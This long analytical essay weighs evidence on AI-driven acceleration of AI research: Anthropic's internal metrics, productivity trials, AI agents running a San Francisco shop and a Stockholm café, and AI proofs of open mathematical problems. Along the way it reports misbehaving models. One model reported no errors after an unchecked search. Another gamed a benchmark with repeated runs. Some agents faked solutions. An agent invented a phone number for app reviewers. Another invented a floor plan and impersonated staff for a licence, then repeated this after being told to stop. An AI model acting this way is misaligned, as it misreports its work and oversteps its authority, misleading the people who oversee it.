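Anthropic recalculates the whole index for every release, so small differences between the scores mean little. In the September calculation, for example, Opus 5 dropped to 160.7 and Mythos 5 to 159.5.

Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line, which Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took as a sign that Mythos owed its lead to its size. However, Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, so Mythos had little time to help build it. Opus 4.8 is slightly better evidence because it came out later, on 28 May. Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

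Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in two months, a rate of about 14 points a year. Anthropic called this inconsistent with compounding acceleration. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one successor, because twice the old pace would have produced a gain of only 4.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of about four points either way. Mythos 5.1 strengthens the case. It scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in the September calculation, for a total gain of about 5 points in five months, compared with about 11 at twice the old pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 accordingly describes the April jump as a one-time event that moved the whole trend line upward.

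Size explains Opus 5 less well. It was the first Opus model to depart from the earlier trend, and if size were the only cause, it should have stayed on it. Anthropic does not see this as a new acceleration but calls the picture "not conclusive". Lessons from building Mythos may have carried over to Opus 5, which would be ordinary progress, but also what someone who believed in the feedback loop would hope to see.

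The index may also overstate how similar Opus 5 is to Mythos. Anthropic gave both models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one attempt, an early version of Opus 5 gave up on avoiding the similar protein and delivered 17 designs. In the other, it got stuck checking its own work and delivered none. Three runs don't prove much, but they suggest that the larger model has an advantage on long projects that an average of benchmarks can miss.

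Epoch's benchmarking, an outside measure, also showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. As a rough guess, five months at the old pace had a 90% chance if the tool view is right and a 65% chance if the threshold view is right, since many of the latter's proponents expect the loop to start later. The likelihood ratio of about 0.7 would lower an undecided person's confidence in the threshold view from 50% to 42%.

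Anthropic has nevertheless become less sure that its AI falls short of the critical threshold for AI research in its safety policy. AI crosses that threshold if it can replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In September, Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 did neither. But it had mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration" in its August risk report, and it says its measurements would be slow to detect a very recent change.

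Outsiders have begun to examine that judgement. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that METR published an assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), discusses automated research under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

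Progress can also look steady when AI is contributing a lot to it. Anthropic believes its use of recent models has been key to maintaining the current pace, which implies that progress would otherwise have slowed as improvements got harder to find. One researcher told Wiblin that a year of his PhD work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Tools improved enormously over that decade, but the field's progress stayed roughly constant.

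### What Anthropic reports about its own work

In mid-2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the most detailed account so far of how much an AI company relies on its own product. Its main figures are:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
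- Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. Wiblin puts the figure nine months earlier at only 10%.
- In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, models beat that choice only about 20% of the time.

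The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within the company, then added that this applied to many teams, not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide share of merged lines was closer to 50%. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said that AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. The trend is clearly upward, but the share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If an engineer spends as long checking Claude's code as she would have spent writing it herself, she saves no time, even if Claude writes all of it.

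Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code is almost certainly larger than the real gain in productivity. Part of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were a real improvement, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

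Claude also graded the programming tasks, counting a session as a success if the model being graded had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. A user who fails to notice a mistake won't correct it, and a judge reading the same conversation may miss it too. Among 886 internal uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one, an engineer asked it to watch a new release. It searched for only one type of error and reported no errors, while 77,000 accumulated under other names. Staff may also bring different problems to a better model, and if those problems are harder, the 76% understates the improvement.

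The result for research suggestions needs even more caution, because the 64% comes entirely from cases that Anthropic selected for containing a human mistake. If the two sets of cases were typical of good and bad decisions, and researchers went wrong one time in ten, Claude's suggestion would be better than the human's about 24% of the time. It would be better in a majority of cases only if researchers went wrong more than 68% of the time. The judge was another copy of Claude, which had information about how each session had ended.

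The comparison between models is more useful, since all of them were tested on the same 129 cases. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, so Mythos Preview's 64% is a noticeable improvement in five months. Even a model that is usually worse than the researcher could help as a second opinion, if the researcher can recognise its good suggestions.

Anthropic's most impressive results come from problems where progress can be scored. In one test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They closed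 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Scores can also mislead the model itself. After speeding up a program for a colleague, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as its "NEW BEST". Measuring research by the number of experiments would have greatly overstated how productive this session was.

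A newer internal test, CoBench, is closer to ordinary work. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful.

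### How far staff can judge their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In a separate survey, only one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The two results are compatible, since a tool can speed up many tasks without being able to take over a job. But the fourfold estimate may be unreliable, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

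In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

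That result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it shows how much the developers misjudged their own speed. They believed that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high, though it also expects Mythos 5.1 to help more than Mythos Preview did.

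METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial seemed to finish tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no gain. AI had also become too popular for the trial's design to work well. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understated its benefit. METR decided to change the method. Both trials predate Mythos, and they timed individual tasks, whereas the dispute is about the progress of a whole laboratory.

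Anthropic estimates that its staff's fourfold productivity gain makes progress less than twice as fast, because good ideas still have to be tested on scarce chips. It thinks doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress only 1.3 times. Greenblatt estimates that the same fourfold gain speeds up progress about 1.75 times, which implies a power of 0.4 and means that less than a sixfold gain would double the pace. Which estimate is right matters at least as much as how accurate the poll is.

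If the true gain is 2.7-fold, progress would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as without AI, depending on whose estimate is right. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index adds 9% to research productivity. The correction would lower that to about 6%, further below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop.

OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI have the same limitation. They measure how much work the companies give to AI and how often it succeeds, but not how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is as a result.

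### What would count as acceleration

At the old pace, the best Claude model of April 2027 should score about 14 points more than Mythos Preview did a year earlier. If Anthropic trains another much larger model and gets another jump like the last one, the gain should be about 20 points. At twice the old pace, it would be about 27. The error bars are narrow enough to separate 14 from 27, but a gain of 20 would be hard to interpret unless Anthropic also said how large its models were. The strongest sign of AI-driven acceleration would be faster gains among models of the same size, confirmed by Epoch's index, while Anthropic's staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

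If there were a bottleneck instead, the amount of code per engineer and the share of research done by AI would keep rising while the index continued to gain 14 points a year. Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. If AI learns to review code and choose among ideas, these bottlenecks should ease within a few releases. But a company short of chips would speed up only slightly, even then.

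## AI agents running an app, a shop and a café

Choosing which research idea to pursue is one of the remaining bottlenecks at Anthropic, and this skill is hard to test because nobody can judge the choice straight away. Most jobs include a lot of work like this. A café manager has to notice that the milk is running out and decide whether a broken fridge matters more than a late delivery, and may not learn for weeks whether the decision was right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to master many tasks long before it can take over such a job, while their opponents expect a much shorter delay. Researchers have begun to test these predictions by giving AI agents real projects and businesses to run.

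### Testing AI outside the laboratory

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call a trial of this kind an open-world evaluation in their 2026 proposal, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The 17 authors, who include Narayanan and CSET's Helen Toner, have differing expectations about AI's future. They list five features, though a trial need not have all of them. The agent works in the real world instead of a sealed test environment. The task would take a person days or weeks, and there are only one or a few such tasks. People can step in when the agent gets stuck. The evaluators judge the work mainly by reading logs of what the agent did instead of computing an average score.

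Benchmarks tend to overstate how close AI is to doing a job, but they can also understate what it can do. An agent that could do the rest of a task can fail it because a website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In an open-world evaluation, a person solves the puzzle and the agent continues. These evaluations aim to find the most an agent can do under good conditions, because that level of performance may soon become common.

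Evaluators therefore have to record exactly how much people helped. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues describe, researchers asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and resorted to tricks that only looked like solutions, but one succeeded with human guidance. Anyone who heard only about that success would badly overestimate what the agent could do alone.

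The result of a single run may also depend heavily on luck, so these trials can't show which of two models is better. The logs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), too many for anyone to read. An agent with internet access may also find a solution that somebody else has posted.

### An iPhone app for $25

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because many benchmarks already test programming, and they were more interested in Apple's submission process. That process requires security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page and a series of forms. Apple's staff then review the submission.

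The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The agent made two errors. It could not find the login details that the researchers had given it for Apple's developer site, so they had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

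Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied. One check every five minutes for ten days is 2,880 checks, at about 34 cents each. Checking once an hour would have avoided most of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had also spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the agent's computer and accounts, but a spammer would need to do that only once. A thousand simple apps might then cost little more than $25,000. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

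The agent was busy for 45 minutes of a ten-day process, so even an infinitely fast agent would have got the app into the store less than an hour sooner. People who hold the tool view emphasise this kind of outside delay. But a human developer would have waited just as long, and the agent did nearly everything the developer would have done.

The task also had an unusually clear end point, because Apple either accepts an app or rejects it. The agent did not have to make money from its breathing app or find out whether people wanted it. The CRUX team planned a new experiment every one or two months, in areas including AI research, AI governance and physical tasks.

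### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, lets AI agents run businesses and observes the results. Its first was a small shop in Anthropic's office, where an agent based on Claude lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. According to Kapoor and colleagues, a second phase with newer models was advertised as making a profit every week, although journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded the agent to give everything away.

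In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 to spend. Luna chose the products, designed the brand and hired staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with pay guaranteed whether or not the agent succeeds.

Luna handles routine management fairly well. It tracks deliveries, deals with suppliers and is flexible about time off. One clerk called it a "decent manager" for this. But it ordered too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom and put the spare ones up for sale. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to pick it up. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.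 Luna first needed a reminder of the attendance policy, which it had written itself.

The shop had $94,000 when it opened and $64,000 by early July, and Wiblin blames the city's rents for most of the loss. By September it had $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter compared the stock of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers to joke Christmas gifts. He had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone, although a clerk standing there could have sold it to him faster.

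It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says its businesses have no human "decision-makers". The reporter thought people still had to approve every decision, and the clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the sales floor unattended, so the shop's results partly reflect his judgement.

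### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona, which sends instructions to human baristas through Slack. Landymore (2026) describes a competent start in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. About 30 people applied for one barista job, some with doctorates, and Mona interviewed a man who had made coffee for four years.

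Mona did much worse at buying supplies. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026). When fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

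Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the mistakes on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no record of placing it. If this is the whole explanation, a simple stock list would prevent many of the mistakes.

Other mistakes have less to do with memory. Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key and nobody was there to open the door. It invented the café's floor plan for the seating permit. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee while applying for an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A stricter limit on what Mona could send to officials would have worked better than an instruction, as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege implies.

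Andon Labs later replaced Google's Gemini, the model behind Mona, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista told a visitor from Nextgov/FCW, a news site about government technology, that Mona had become much fussier and now checked the stock down to the last box. But the café had no cinnamon buns on the day of the visit because Mona had not ordered any.

Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that the café had 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left in June from an initial 300,000 (about $28,000). Other accounts put the starting sum at $18,000 or $21,000 but agree that little was left. PBS reported sales of more than $5,700 in the first few weeks, and Wiblin gives a total of $10,378 by early July. More than half of the sales therefore came in those first few weeks, which suggests that many early customers came for the novelty.

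Setup costs no longer explain the café's losses, although Andon Labs' staff hoped in May that they were the main cause. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Ten cups of coffee wouldn't come close to covering a human manager's salary either, so the more basic problem is a lack of customers. The café had almost no money in June but was still operating in November, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more, whereas an ordinary owner might have had to close.

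Neither business can be compared with a human-run one that has the same rent and budget, so nobody knows how much of the loss the AI caused. Wiblin thinks most new cafés run by people also fail within a few years. The threshold view does not require AI to run a café in 2026, and even *AI 2027* said it would not be very surprising if AI still failed at booking a flight in 2029. As a rough guess, results this poor had a 90% chance under the tool view and a 75% chance under the threshold view. That likelihood ratio of 0.83 would lower an undecided person's confidence in the threshold view from 50% to 45%.

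### Winning comparisons without finishing the job

Other tests are more realistic than an ordinary benchmark but less realistic than running a real café. Wiblin gave the results below in July 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Defined computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
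| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | The best models finished with about $10,000; a good human player might make over $60,000 |
| AI Village | Real projects, alone or in a group of AI agents | $2,000 raised for charity, 23 people at an event in a park, 98 newsletter subscribers |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable 5 completed everything in an assignment about 3% of the time |

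OpenAI originally had people compare the GDPval answers, but the recent scores come from AI graders, which may favour AI answers. Still, less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved. In the vending-machine test, models with better ethics sometimes earn less because ruthless tactics are profitable there. The best strategy is also odd, as it involves talking suppliers into nearly free stock and selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. A sensible human player would work this out, but the models rarely do.

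Fable 5 can win nearly every comparison in GDPval yet complete few assignments in AA-Briefcase because the two tests set different standards. GDPval measures which of two answers is better, while completing an assignment in AA-Briefcase means meeting every requirement. Suppose a report has 33 requirements, and a professional meets 28 while the AI meets 31. The AI wins the comparison, but its report is still incomplete. Small chances of failure add up, as in the earlier fifty-step job. An AI with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement will meet all 33 only 3% of the time, but at 99% it will do so 72% of the time, so a low score for complete assignments could rise very quickly. Interpreting the 3% also requires knowing how often a professional meets every requirement.

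The tests also differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. A GDPval task comes from an experienced professional who has already decided what the client needs. AA-Briefcase gives the model thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands from several people, so the model has to work out what matters before it can start. Agents in the AI Village aren't given a folder of files at all. They used to lose track of what they were doing, and now they spend too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

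### Why messy work lags behind

One explanation is a lack of feedback. Reinforcement learning suits programming because tests can check each attempt within seconds. A café's monthly accounts give one result, which depends on the weather and a new rival across the street as well as the manager's decisions, so the manager may never find out which decision was the mistake. Wiblin considers this the strongest argument against expecting AGI soon. The explanation fits the behavior of Luna and the models in the vending-machine test, which handle everyday tasks but do little strategic planning.

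People who expect slow progress also point to a long tail of rare problems. Suppose there are 200 different mishaps that each happen at a café once in 1,000 days on average. The café will have some mishap about every five days, but a 300-day trial has only a 26% chance of including any particular one. Across a thousand cafés, each mishap would happen about once a day, and developers could learn to prevent it. If most jobs are like this, AI has to be in wide use before it becomes reliable, just as self-driving cars had to spend years on the road.

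That may be true of the delivery to a locked door, but running out of bread is among the most common problems for a café. Many of Mona's failures look like weaknesses in basic planning and memory, which better models and software could fix without experience from a thousand cafés. Developers could also simulate some of the missing experience, though a simulation contains only the mishaps its designers thought of. Real experience may also become easier to collect. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents.

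People who expect faster progress think general improvements will carry over to messy work. Programmers were giving whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5 just two months after critics argued, in late 2025, that agents would not be useful without a major advance such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could see, nobody had made that advance. More training and computing power had reduced the errors at each step enough to make the agents useful. The same might happen with management. In the vending-machine test, the best models' results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, and Kapoor and colleagues note that agents in the AI Village invented facts and got stuck in unproductive loops less often in late 2025. Wiblin's overall assessment is that agents still fail, but no longer catastrophically.

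AI's success at programming is weaker evidence than it seems that AI will succeed at other work, because code provides quick feedback that a café lacks, and AI companies worked harder on programming than on anything else. The key question is how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at other work, and Wiblin knows of no published measurement that answers it. If the effect is small, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a shop. It might still automate much of AI research, since nobody knows how much messy work that requires.

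### Whether the gap is closing

AI is getting better at both clean and messy work, but the existing tests can't show which is improving faster, because the answer depends on the units. In less than a year, the best models' success rate on GDPval, counting ties as successes, rose from about 40% to about 95%. Over roughly the same period, earnings in the vending-machine test rose tenfold, which is a larger relative increase. As a share of the $60,000 that a good human might make, however, they rose only from 2% to 17%, which is a smaller gain in percentage points.

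GDPval scores are also close to the maximum, so the benchmark will soon stop measuring progress on clean work. For messy work, the AI Village has changed its projects, models and technical set-up so often that its early and late results are hard to compare. At the café, the model changed while the novelty was wearing off, so nobody can separate the two effects.

A better measurement would give AI the same assignments in two versions. In the clean version, a professional would write a brief, select the relevant files and list the requirements. In the messy version, the AI would get the original inbox and have to ask people for anything missing. Professionals would do both versions too, and evaluators would test each new generation of models several times on fresh assignments of the same kind. The evaluators could then compare the two versions by the length of assignment, in human working time,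 that AI completes in half its attempts.

Suppose that length is 40 hours for clean assignments and 2 hours for messy ones, and that a year later the figures are 320 and 32. The ratio between them would have fallen from 20 to 10, so the gap would be closing in relative terms, even though the difference had grown from 38 hours to 288. If both lengths instead grew eightfold, doubling every four months, the ratio would stay at 20 and AI's progress on messy work would remain about 17 months behind its progress on clean work.

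Andon Labs could make a similar comparison by running several shops with the same budget and similar rents, some under human managers and some under successive AI models. Profit alone would be a noisy measure, because a good location can make up for many bad decisions. The number of times per week that a person has to correct or overrule the manager would show a trend sooner, provided that the clerks also recorded the instructions they ignored.

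## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

Unlike running a café, proving a theorem involves an exactly stated problem and a proof that is either valid or not, and it doesn't depend on suppliers. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and one that had been open since 1859. These results challenge the joint prediction of November 2025 that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. Whether they refute it depends on who chose each problem, who found the approach and what the AI did by itself.

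### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. Erdős found that a finer grid can give more pairs. With one-unit spacing, each point inside the grid has four others exactly one unit away. If the spacing is 1/√65 of a unit, each point well inside the grid has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

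Erdős chose the spacing carefully and reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a positive constant. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

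Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that contain far more numbers of size exactly 1. Adding any of those numbers to a point gives another point one unit away, so each produces unit distances throughout the arrangement. The proof requires an infinite sequence of such systems, each larger than the last but still tightly packed. Number theorists had known how to construct such a sequence since the 1960s, but nobody had used it to solve this problem.

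OpenAI's staff chose the unit distance conjecture from a collection of Erdős problems on which they were testing a general-purpose model, and did not suggest an approach. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The paper, by nine mathematicians, also gives a shorter proof that people had checked. The model's proof relied on many prime numbers, whereas Sawin needed only one.

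Mathematicians disagree about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas", while Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that it had invented nothing fundamentally new. Thomas Bloom said people had missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about a distant field to complete the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

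Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. If each hint is one of a thousand standard moves, three hints allow a billion combinations, but a patient searcher can discard most early. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought proving it would have required a major new idea. He still expected AI to produce many solutions that would be harder to explain away.

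Luck may have played a part in which problem was solved. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one, and as Wiblin noted, OpenAI had not said how much computing power it used on all its attempts. However, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that reached the same central idea in 15 rounds of exploration. A second success makes luck a less likely explanation, though the researchers chose this problem already knowing that AI could solve it.

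### Fluids, fast arithmetic and permanents

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed becoming infinite somewhere. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, but that earlier human research makes it harder to assign credit. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger solution on 20 November, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

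In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Kai Williams counts 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 from Quanta Magazine, which reported that most came from a single prompt.

That month OpenAI also published new algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as recorded music into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements, and the fast method engineers have used since the 1960s takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is a trillion steps compared with 20 million. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the AI-generated algorithms need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying two n-digit numbers. According to a note by the mathematician David Harvey, most experts had thought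 that n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method for computing the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps in the standard model of such calculations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof. People had posed the question long before. If the October algorithms came from single prompts, like most of that month's results, people supplied nothing else.

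The VP ≠ VNP problem concerns two ways of adding up products from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut. A 100-by-100 determinant takes roughly 300,000 multiplications, while the standard method for a permanent of the same size takes more than 10^30. Theorists had conjectured since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

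On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture, both with computer-checkable versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem was one of the best-known in its field, so choosing it took no special insight. Because two companies' models proved it, the result probably did not depend on one exceptionally gifted person guiding the AI.

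### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the best standard formula predicts about 130 more. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. For a million, it implies an error of less than 550, and the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives the technical version, which is that a function encoding the primes equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some trivial cases.

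Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. He published no readable argument, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers verified it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it long before the proof existed.
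- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement, and not one that somebody has subtly altered.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof, so a bug in one of them cannot explain the result.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files himself and found no hidden assumptions. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed. Checking an ordinary proof takes much longer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but according to Torres, readers with AI models reported problems within about eight hours.

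Alpöge did much more than pose the question to Claude. As a student, he planned to work on the hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every technique that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that Alpöge built on, to 16 November. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

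One of Claude's suggestions particularly surprised Alpöge. An older proof of a related, simpler result depends on counting certain zeros several times over, a step that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating that step with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum that runs up to a million, the chain would have 1,000 links. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the mathematics in this part of the proof, and he relied partly on Claude's summary to describe it.

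A person therefore chose the problem and guided the first part of the work, and AI did the last part, which that person could not have led. AI did more than assist, but it did not work independently. The unit distance proof is much better evidence that AI can work alone, although the Riemann hypothesis is by far the more important theorem.

### What "independently" has to mean

The joint statement in Asterisk did not define "independently". It could mean that AI answers a question without help from people once someone has posed it. On that reading, the prediction failed in May 2026, six months after its publication. Universities already apply this standard to doctoral students, who often get a problem from a supervisor and still receive the credit for solving it. Erdős offered money for solutions to his problems, and Bloom concluded that the AI had "solved a $500 Erdős problem".

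"Independently" could also mean that AI chooses its own questions, recognises which answers matter and decides what to study next. On that reading, the prediction still holds. All the famous problems of 2026 came from people, and in its announcement OpenAI left the choice of problems and the interpretation of results to people. In the same sentence, the signatories predict that people will still do most jobs, which supports this reading. They may have been picturing an AI that could replace a scientist, which would need all three abilities.

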